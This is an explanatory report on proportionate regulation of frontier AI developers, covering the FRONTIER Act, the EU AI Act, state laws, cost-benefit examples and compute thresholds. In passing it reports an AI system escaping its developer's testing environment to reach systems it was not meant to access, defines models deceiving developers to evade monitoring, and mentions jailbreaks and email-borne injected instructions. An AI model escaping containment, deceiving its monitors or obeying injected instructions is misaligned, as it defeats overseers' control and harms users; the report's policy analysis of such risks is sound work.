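# Safety Standards and Proportionate Regulation for Frontier AI Developers

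## Frontier AI developers and the rules proposed for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, because its developer trained it on a very broad range of material rather than for one job. Capabilities advance, so last year's leading model may be ordinary today, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. Most of them use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer uses to modify the model after the original training run.

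Few companies develop frontier models. By mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. The agreements are voluntary, so this list may not include every frontier developer.

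Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. The weights scale the signals that pass between the network's artificial neurons, and so determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware to run them gains the model's capabilities without paying for the training. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared therefore include a duty to protect the weights from theft.

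### The harms in view

American frontier bills aim at catastrophic risk and leave most everyday harm to other laws. In the FRONTIER Act the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available. A model that repeats what a library book already contains does not count.
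- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

All the US bills in the CSIS comparison cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The European Union uses a broader concept, systemic risk, which also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

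In July 2026, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, cited a loss of control from that same week. She said one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never meant to access (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, an escape like that is a catastrophic risk only if it could plausibly lead to deaths or damage on the scale above. But the bill lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that a developer must report. The others are unauthorised access to the weights, actual catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

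### Why these models are hard to regulate

Governments already regulate dangerous products, and many AI rules apply to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that this would not be enough for frontier AI. Its 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes, law, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper does not commit their employers to anything. It sets out three problems.

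Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. As developers add computing power and data, a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills can jump. The paper cites language models that improved quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real such jumps are, but the argument does not depend on them, because capability also grows after release. Users find better prompts (such as asking a model to reason step by step), train the model further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or other tools. Nobody can test a general-purpose model in advance for every task it might be good at.

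Misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and then follow. Better training may fix some of this, but it helps less when the harm depends on context the developer cannot see, as it often does. The paper's example is copywriting, a skill that can be used to write a company's internal newsletter or propaganda. Developers also cannot build safeguards against capabilities they have not found.

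In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. A capability can spread beyond its first developer when the developer publishes the model's weights, a rival reproduces the work, or someone steals it. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Criminals and hostile governments can be among those who obtain the weights, and regulators have little power over either.

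The problems make each other worse. A company may release a model with a capability it missed and safeguards that weren't designed for that capability. By the time anyone notices, the model may already have been copied elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules to begin during development and continue after release.

In 2023 this was largely an argument about models that did not exist yet. The paper granted that deployed models did not appear to have capabilities this severe, and that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute. The first concession is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The existence of this capability does not settle how much harm will follow, since defenders can use it to find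 and patch the same vulnerabilities, as the 2023 paper had noted.

The paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. The first is standard setting, in which experts from several sectors define safe practices that lawmakers may later turn into legal requirements. The second is giving regulators visibility into what companies are building, through disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to secure compliance, which could range from voluntary certification to licensing or a supervisory authority that can impose penalties. The three depend on each other, because an authority needs written standards to enforce and information about companies to detect breaches.

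The paper also proposed some initial standards for developers. They should assess a model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it after release. Risk assessment and mitigation are now widely accepted, and CSIS found both in all nine frameworks it compared. There is still no such agreement on outside examination, and legislators in California and New York both removed a requirement for it from their bills before passing them. Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but judged it unlikely to be enough.

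### Kinds of rule

The rules on offer differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce, like the safety commitments that 20 AI companies signed in connection with the Seoul summit of May 2024.
2. A code of practice spells out how a developer can meet a more general duty, as the code under the EU AI Act does.
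3. A disclosure duty makes a developer publish or report what it does about risk, and leaves most of the choice of measures to the developer.
4. An audit brings in an outsider to check the developer's practice, either against its own promises or against a test of whether its safeguards are adequate.
5. Testing before release puts the model itself in front of a government body or another examiner while there is still time to hold it back.
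6. A licence makes a developer wait for permission, and a power to stop lets an authority restrict or halt a model that already exists.

This order is approximate. The CAISI agreements provide for testing before release but are voluntary, and a superficial audit may burden a company less than a demanding disclosure law.

Safety rules differ in who writes and enforces them, as well as in how much they demand. Under self-governance, companies set, apply and enforce their own rules. Under co-regulation, the law sets the duty and a code or standard written with industry supplies the detail. Under binding regulation, a public authority sets the rules and backs them with penalties. Real schemes mix these approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to write its own safety framework, with minimum contents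 fixed by the government and compliance checked every year by an outside auditor. A breach could cost the developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

### From 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, AI safety was a top policy priority. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, and the EU enacted its AI Act in June. Support for safety rules then weakened, and in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

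The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, set out to remove regulation, and the government's AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. California then enacted a disclosure law, S.B. 53, in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December, the same month President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to CSIS, the source for most of this chronology, the most burdensome state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. The passage of these bills shows that legislators and companies could agree on them, but it is weaker evidence of whether they change what companies do.

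In the spring of 2026, Mythos led the administration to reconsider its opposition to new AI regulation. The White House considered requiring the most capable models to go through a process before release, but settled in June for an order that lets companies choose whether to give the government early access. Illinois had just passed its own bill, S.B. 315, which mandated outside evaluation. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos and another model, Fable, showing that existing law already gave it binding power over particular models.

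Congress moved more slowly. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

One House bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, combines several of these kinds of rule. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released for comment on 4 June. That draft would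 have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill narrows this preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects it regulates, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record kept by the legislative tracking service LegiScan, showed no further step by early September. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Subramanyam had been pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing. The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors have to start again.

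Its prospects after that depend on how many votes it can win in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, and puts the Democrats at perhaps 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a bill must also survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's figures the Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so a bill without Republican support could not survive a veto.

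On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which also has sponsors from both parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists much the same core measures as the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. The clearest difference is that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties of these kinds on developers, whereas the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling", would let them go further.

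## What makes a regulation proportionate

A regulation is proportionate if it serves its aim, burdens people no more than is necessary to achieve that aim, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. A law requiring AI companies to post a safety notice on their office doors would impose almost no burden, but it would fail the first condition because it would not protect anyone. A ban on training frontier models would reduce the risk from them, but it would fail the second condition if a milder rule reduced the risk as much.

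EU law turns this idea into a test that courts apply. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, among the treaty's *Common Provisions*, lays down that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Courts usually take the test in three steps, which ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, defines like this:

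1. Suitability: the measure can achieve its stated objective.
2. Necessity: no less restrictive measure was available.
3. Proportionality in the narrow sense: the benefit of reaching the objective exceeds the harm the measure causes.

The necessity step only compares measures that work. A cheaper rule that achieves much less doesn't show that the dearer one was unnecessary.

How strictly a court applies the steps matters as much as the steps themselves. In 2009 the EU limited MMT, a manganese additive that raises the octane level of petrol, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton Chemical, which makes MMT, argued that this amounted to a ban. No public or independent body had assessed MMT's effects on health, and studies by carmakers and MMT producers reached widely different conclusions. The Court of Justice upheld the limit in *Afton Chemical Limited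 v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010). The judges held that lawmakers need broad discretion when they make political choices and complex assessments, so a court should strike down such a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The limit was also easier to justify because it was temporary. The European Commission had to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, and lawmakers could then revise the limit.

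Courts review the proportionality of the EU's own laws leniently. National governments usually have to show that they used the least restrictive means, according to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), and *Principle of Proportionality* adds that they carry the burden of proof when they restrict the EU's economic freedoms. A frontier developer that challenged the EU AI Act itself as disproportionate would therefore probably lose, but it might do better by challenging how regulators apply the Act. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate their systemic risks, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* describes the challenge as getting meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice also lists proportionality to systemic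 risk among its principles.

### A compulsory audit, step by step

American courts do not generally apply this test to economic legislation, but it is still useful for examining a rule. One example is the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, in which an outsider checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The audit is meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

The audit is suitable if it contributes to that aim, which it probably does indirectly. A company that expects an outsider to read its records has more reason to run the tests it promised. But a company with an empty framework could follow it perfectly and pass, so the audit's suitability is limited by the minimum contents the government sets for frameworks.

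It is harder to show that the yearly audit is necessary. Publishing the framework is less burdensome, but leaves outsiders to take the company's word that it follows it. Whistleblower protection is also less burdensome and might expose breaches that no auditor would find, though it works only if an employee knows of the breach and is willing to report it. Unannounced spot checks by a government inspector may be the strongest alternative. If they caught as many breaches with less disruption, the yearly audit would fail the necessity test. Frontier audits are too new for anyone to have much evidence either way.

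The last step is to weigh the audit's remaining burden against the harm it prevents. The burden includes the auditor's fee, staff time and a security risk. The auditor gets access to unredacted records, personnel and systems, and every extra person with access could leak something. The U.S. House of Representatives bill reduces that risk by letting the developer require that the review take place on its premises and forbid copying, but these restrictions may also make the audit less thorough. The harm prevented can't be measured as directly as the auditor's fee.

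### Cost-benefit analysis, risk-based rules and precaution

US agencies rely on cost-benefit analysis. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has directed them to adopt a regulation only if they can reasonably conclude that its benefits justify its costs. The order doesn't bind Congress, so Congress doesn't have to do this analysis for the FRONTIER Act itself, but the order would affect the detailed rules that the Commerce Department would write under the Act.

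The European and American methods can lead to different results. Under the EU test, the legislature first chooses how much protection it wants, and a measure passes the necessity step if no milder one would provide that protection. Suppose that lawmakers want to halve a risk and that only government approval before release can do it. Approval is then necessary, whatever it costs, and can fail only at the final weighing, where courts are reluctant to second-guess lawmakers. Cost-benefit analysis, the American method, also evaluates the level of protection itself. If another rule delivered three fifths of the reduction for a hundredth of the cost, an economist would ask whether the remaining reduction was worth the extra cost. Making such comparisons requires putting a number on every cost and benefit.

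Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties where the risk is greater. The AI Act follows this approach, and the European Commission's *Recital 26* page states the principle of tailoring the type and content of rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks. This helps make regulation proportionate but doesn't guarantee it, since a legislature can rank risks badly, or rank them correctly and still set every duty too high. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports the approach but argues that important provisions of the AI Act do not follow it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's system as risk-based, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. This is a similar weakness, because size is only a proxy for risk.

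The precautionary principle concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In the MMT case, the Court of Justice said that lawmakers must identify the possible harm and assess it with the most reliable data available. If the studies are inconclusive but real harm to health is likely should the risk materialise, lawmakers may restrict the product without waiting for proof, as long as the restriction is objective and non-discriminatory. Proportionality still limits how far the restriction goes and how long it lasts. In an opinion excerpted in *CJEU*, a case record from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the court that precautionary measures are essentially provisional and that lawmakers must cancel them when new findings resolve the concerns that prompted them.

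### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this the benchmark for assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are adequate.

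The natural reading is that a model passes if B > p × C, where B is its expected benefit per year, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and C is the cost of that catastrophe.

This definition resembles cost-benefit analysis, but it compares a model's total benefits with its total risks, whereas a good regulator compares the costs and benefits of each additional safeguard. For example, a hypothetical model might produce $20 billion of benefits a year and have a 1.5% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $15 billion a year, so the model passes. If a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5%, it would save $10 billion a year in expected losses. Leaving it out would be absurd, yet the definition doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweighed the risk. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk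 its developer may leave in place. A requirement to add any safeguard that is worth its cost would close this gap.

The definition also leaves open what counts as a benefit. If a rival already sells a model nearly as good, most of the value to users would exist without the new model, and counting only the improvement could change the result from a pass to a fail. The definition excludes everyday harms such as fraud from the risks.

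Someone has to supply the estimates used to judge proportionality. An organisation applying for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every element of its plan adequate. But the methods in that plan concern safety, and no provision requires anyone to estimate benefits. The developer knows the most about the benefits and has an obvious incentive to overstate them.

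The bill is also vague about who loses if the evidence is unclear. The words "adequate to ensure" suggest that doubt should count against the developer. But the penalties are for things like failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access or not answering its recommendations, and do not expressly cover failing the test. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, the Secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports it. The order requires an imminent catastrophic risk but no weighing of benefits, so the Secretary could stop even a very useful model.

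### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A government can choose one of three rules, or none:

- Disclosure costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 10%.
- Audits cost $50 million and cut it by 30%.
- Approval before release costs $5 billion, mostly in delay, and cuts it by 50%.

The reductions are relative, so a 10% cut takes a probability of 0.1% down to 0.09%.

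At a yearly probability of 0.1%, the expected loss with no rule is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Disclosure avoids $100 million of that, audits $300 million and approval $500 million. Moving from disclosure to audits is worthwhile because it avoids another $200 million in expected losses for an extra $45 million. Moving from audits to approval also avoids another $200 million, but it costs an extra $4.95 billion, far more than it saves.

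The table shows the net benefit of each rule, meaning the expected loss it avoids minus its cost, at three probabilities.

| Rule | 0.1% a year | 2% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disclosure | $95 million | $1.995 billion | $2.995 billion |
| Audits | $250 million | $5.95 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Approval | −$4.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Approval becomes a better choice than audits when its extra 20 percentage points of reduction are worth more than its extra cost. The value equals the cost when 0.2 × p × $1 trillion = $4.95 billion, so p = 2.475%, or about 2.5%. By the same calculation, audits become a better choice than disclosure when p exceeds 0.0225%.

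In the 2% column, approval is the wrong choice because audits do better. Its supporters could still truthfully say that it pays for itself, since it is worth $5 billion more than having no rule at all. Any study that compares a strict rule only with doing nothing can mistakenly favor that rule when another option would do better.

So the choice between audits and approval depends on whether the yearly probability of catastrophe is above or below about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Nobody can yet measure that probability, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to count, and experts' estimates are judgements. But in this example audits come out best anywhere between about 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 40, so people who disagree a great deal about the danger could still agree to require them.

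The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. If approval cut the probability by 40% instead of 50%, its break-even point would double to about 5%. If the catastrophe cost only $1 billion, the minimum property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition, at a probability of 0.1% even disclosure would cost more than it saved.

### Extreme losses

The example has a single catastrophe with a fixed loss, but real disasters vary in size. Suppose the chance of a loss of at least a given size falls tenfold each time that size grows tenfold. Then losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the expected loss as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount again. The expected loss therefore grows without limit unless something caps the size of losses.

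The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate policy has a problem of this kind. People have seen few extreme outcomes, so they are unsure how likely such outcomes are, and this uncertainty fattens the tail of the distribution. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more the poorer people are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together these imply what he called the dismal theorem, that society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid a small chance of ruin.

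William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit. Robert Pindyck showed that if that value is capped, fat tails do not necessarily justify spending more than thin ones. A practical objection is that the same argument would justify unlimited spending against pandemics and asteroids, and no society has the resources to do that for every threat. The argument can even count against strict AI rules if AI might help prevent some other disaster.

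The critics are right that the theorem can't be used to set a budget for AI safety. It is still a reason to treat the estimates with caution, because the answer can depend more on what an analyst assumes about the worst cases than on any data. In the worked example, raising the cost of the catastrophe from $1 trillion to $10 trillion lowers the break-even point for approval from 2.5% to 0.25%.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

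Waiting has value when a step is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, because one can still take the step later but cannot undo it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about environmental policy in 1974. It applies well to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them, but less well to regulation as a whole. Legislators can repeal a rule, but companies do not get back the years they lost to it, and agencies are hard to abolish.

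Waiting also has a downside, which we can show by extending the worked example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.59%, well below the break-even point, so the government should choose audits. But if the true probability is 5%, approval would have been better by $5.05 billion a year, because it would have avoided an extra $10 billion in losses for an extra $4.95 billion in cost. Knowing the true probability in advance would therefore be worth 10% of $5.05 billion, or about $505 million a year, which is ten times the cost of the audits. Rules that produce evidence can be worth more than the harm they directly prevent, and a simple table of costs and benefits omits the value of that evidence.

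The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) reached a similar position without calculations. It judged that frontier systems posed limited security risks at the time and that a restrictive approach was "not justified today". It recommended a narrow bill that would build the government's capacity, improve the science of evaluating models, and at first place binding duties only on well-resourced developers. Its advice to gather information early has held up much better than its judgement about risk, which became outdated when Mythos appeared less than two years later.

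Caution can also deprive people of benefits, and these losses are easy to miss because the people who would have gained seldom know it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The MMT case is a poor guide to AI in this respect, because less than 0.1% of fuel sold in the EU contained metallic additives and the public gave up very little. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research could lead to deaths, so there would be health reasons both for and against the delay.

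### Rules that wait for a trigger

When the probability of a harm is unknown, lawmakers can use an if-then rule, which imposes a duty only once a stated condition is met. For example, a rule could require a developer to have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. People who think no model will ever be able to do this can accept the rule because it should impose little burden, and those who expect such a model next year get the safeguards in time.

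A regulation's trigger has to be something people can observe. Legislators can't use a threshold such as a 2.5% yearly probability of harm, because nobody can observe that probability directly, so they need a substitute, such as a result on a specified test. A weak test may miss a dangerous capability, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to test thoroughly, since finding the capability would bring new costs. Safeguards and trained inspectors also take time to prepare. The trigger should therefore be set some way below the level of capability that is dangerous, and some of the preparation has to happen before any developer reaches the trigger.

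The FRONTIER Act has a more administrative trigger. The largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. This avoids imposing a duty that nobody could fulfil, but it also means the duty would never begin if the government never licensed a suitable IVO.

When the science is uncertain, the default legislators choose for when evidence never arrives matters more than the wording of the trigger. The EU's limit on the fuel additive MMT applied while the EU developed its test method, was due to tighten in 2014, and could rise only if a risk assessment justified it. Producers therefore stayed restricted as long as the evidence was missing, which gave them a reason to want good research. Under a typical if-then rule for AI, the developer stays unrestricted if the evidence never arrives.

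### Resilience as an alternative

The rules discussed so far act on the developer, but another approach is to make society better able to withstand harm from AI. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad portfolio of defences, in which aligning models with human intentions is only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping models from people who would misuse them. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress.

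Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also finds much discussion of building and aligning AI systems but little about preparing society to absorb them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for resilience because safeguards on models can fail, and because many dangerous capabilities are hard to restrict without also losing good uses.

Requirements for audits or approval would fail the necessity step if resilience could do the same job with less burden. Resilience comes fairly close for some cyberattacks, because patched software resists an attack whichever model the attacker used. But defenders need warning and time to prepare, which depend partly on developers testing their models, reporting the results and sometimes holding back a release. Better detection and vaccines would help against a biological weapon, but they may take years to build. Resilience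 measures at hospitals and power companies also cannot replace a developer's protection of its own model weights.

The argument about slow organisational change also has a gap, because it does not apply to criminals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that safety concerns keep the adoption of AI in some fields decades behind invention, and cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. Hospitals have good reason to be slow, but a criminal can use a new model without going through a procurement process.

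Resilience therefore mostly complements rules on developers, though it changes which rules are worth having. Suppose it halved the damage from a catastrophe in the worked example to $500 billion. The break-even point for approval would rise from about 2.5% to about 5%. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, audits would still be worth their extra cost over disclosure, gaining $100 million for $45 million. Better defences weaken the case for expensive delay much more than the case for cheap oversight. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) also supports developer transparency and independent audits.

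Resilience looks like the least restrictive option partly because hospitals, utilities, software maintainers and taxpayers pay for it rather than the developer. A fair comparison has to count their costs too.

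## Which developers the rules should cover

An audit that is a small expense for one company can ruin another, so whether a rule is proportionate depends partly on who has to follow it. Legislators have four ways to decide which developers to cover. They can look at the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do, or they can let a regulator designate particular models. Most frontier laws combine two or more of these.

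Of the four criteria, capability is the closest to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test. A developer knows its budget and the size of its planned training run months earlier, so laws that aim to cover development as well as release tend to start from compute or money.

### Counting training compute

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train most language models:

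C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, nearly all of which are weights. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

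Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. It is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

Now suppose the developer spends another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. The total rises to 1.16 × 10²⁶, which crosses the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act and the California and New York laws all count this later training. If they counted only the original run, the developer could more than triple its training compute without being covered.

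### The lines in the EU, California and New York

According to guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The underlying test, set out in Prighter's copy of the relevant articles, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, is whether the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. They can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but they have to demonstrate it.

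The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study by the Commission's research centre that proposes the number of users as another indicator. A less capable model could do more damage to society than a far more capable one if it had hundreds of millions of users and the other had only a thousand.

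California and New York both apply a compute test and then a revenue test. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use nearly identical definitions. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test.

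Some duties in both laws apply to developers below the revenue line, although CSIS describes the laws as covering only those above it. Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, while only large ones have to publish a safety framework. In New York, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing a smaller company's duties.

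The American definitions are less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. They count the compute from the original training run and later modifications together, so on a literal reading a start-up that makes a small change to a 10²⁶-operation model might become a frontier developer. In the EU, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

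### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act also starts at 10²⁶ operations, then sorts developers by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Affiliates count towards both totals, and the calculation starts again on the first day of each month. Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Large developers have to publish a framework and hire an auditor to check their compliance every year. Very large developers also have to retain an IVO.

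Three invented companies show how the tests differ. Alder sells a popular AI assistant. Birch is a research laboratory with rich investors and no product. Cedar built the model in the compute example.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of largest model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.16 × 10²⁶ |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $6 billion | $2 million | $300 million |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $9 billion | $5 million | $600 million |
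| AI development spending, last 36 months | $14 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| EU, if it offers the model there | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| California and New York | Large | Frontier, not large | Frontier, not large |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Frontier, not large | Large |

The FRONTIER Act requires a published framework and a yearly audit from Cedar but not from Birch, which has trained a bigger model and spent six times as much, because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. This is a weakness in the bill because someone can steal a model's weights, or the model can escape its developer's control, before the developer has sold anything. A company that has spent $12 billion can afford an auditor, so it doesn't need a revenue test, which is usually meant to spare companies that can't afford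 to comply. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test would fix the weakness without affecting small start-ups.

Cedar's revenue is too low for the states' upper tier but twelve times the federal bill's minimum. If it had skipped the reinforcement learning, it would have fallen outside all three American regimes, even with the same revenue and about the same budget.

### How many models are above the lines

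In the latest count, CSIS used Epoch AI's data as of May 2026 and found three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

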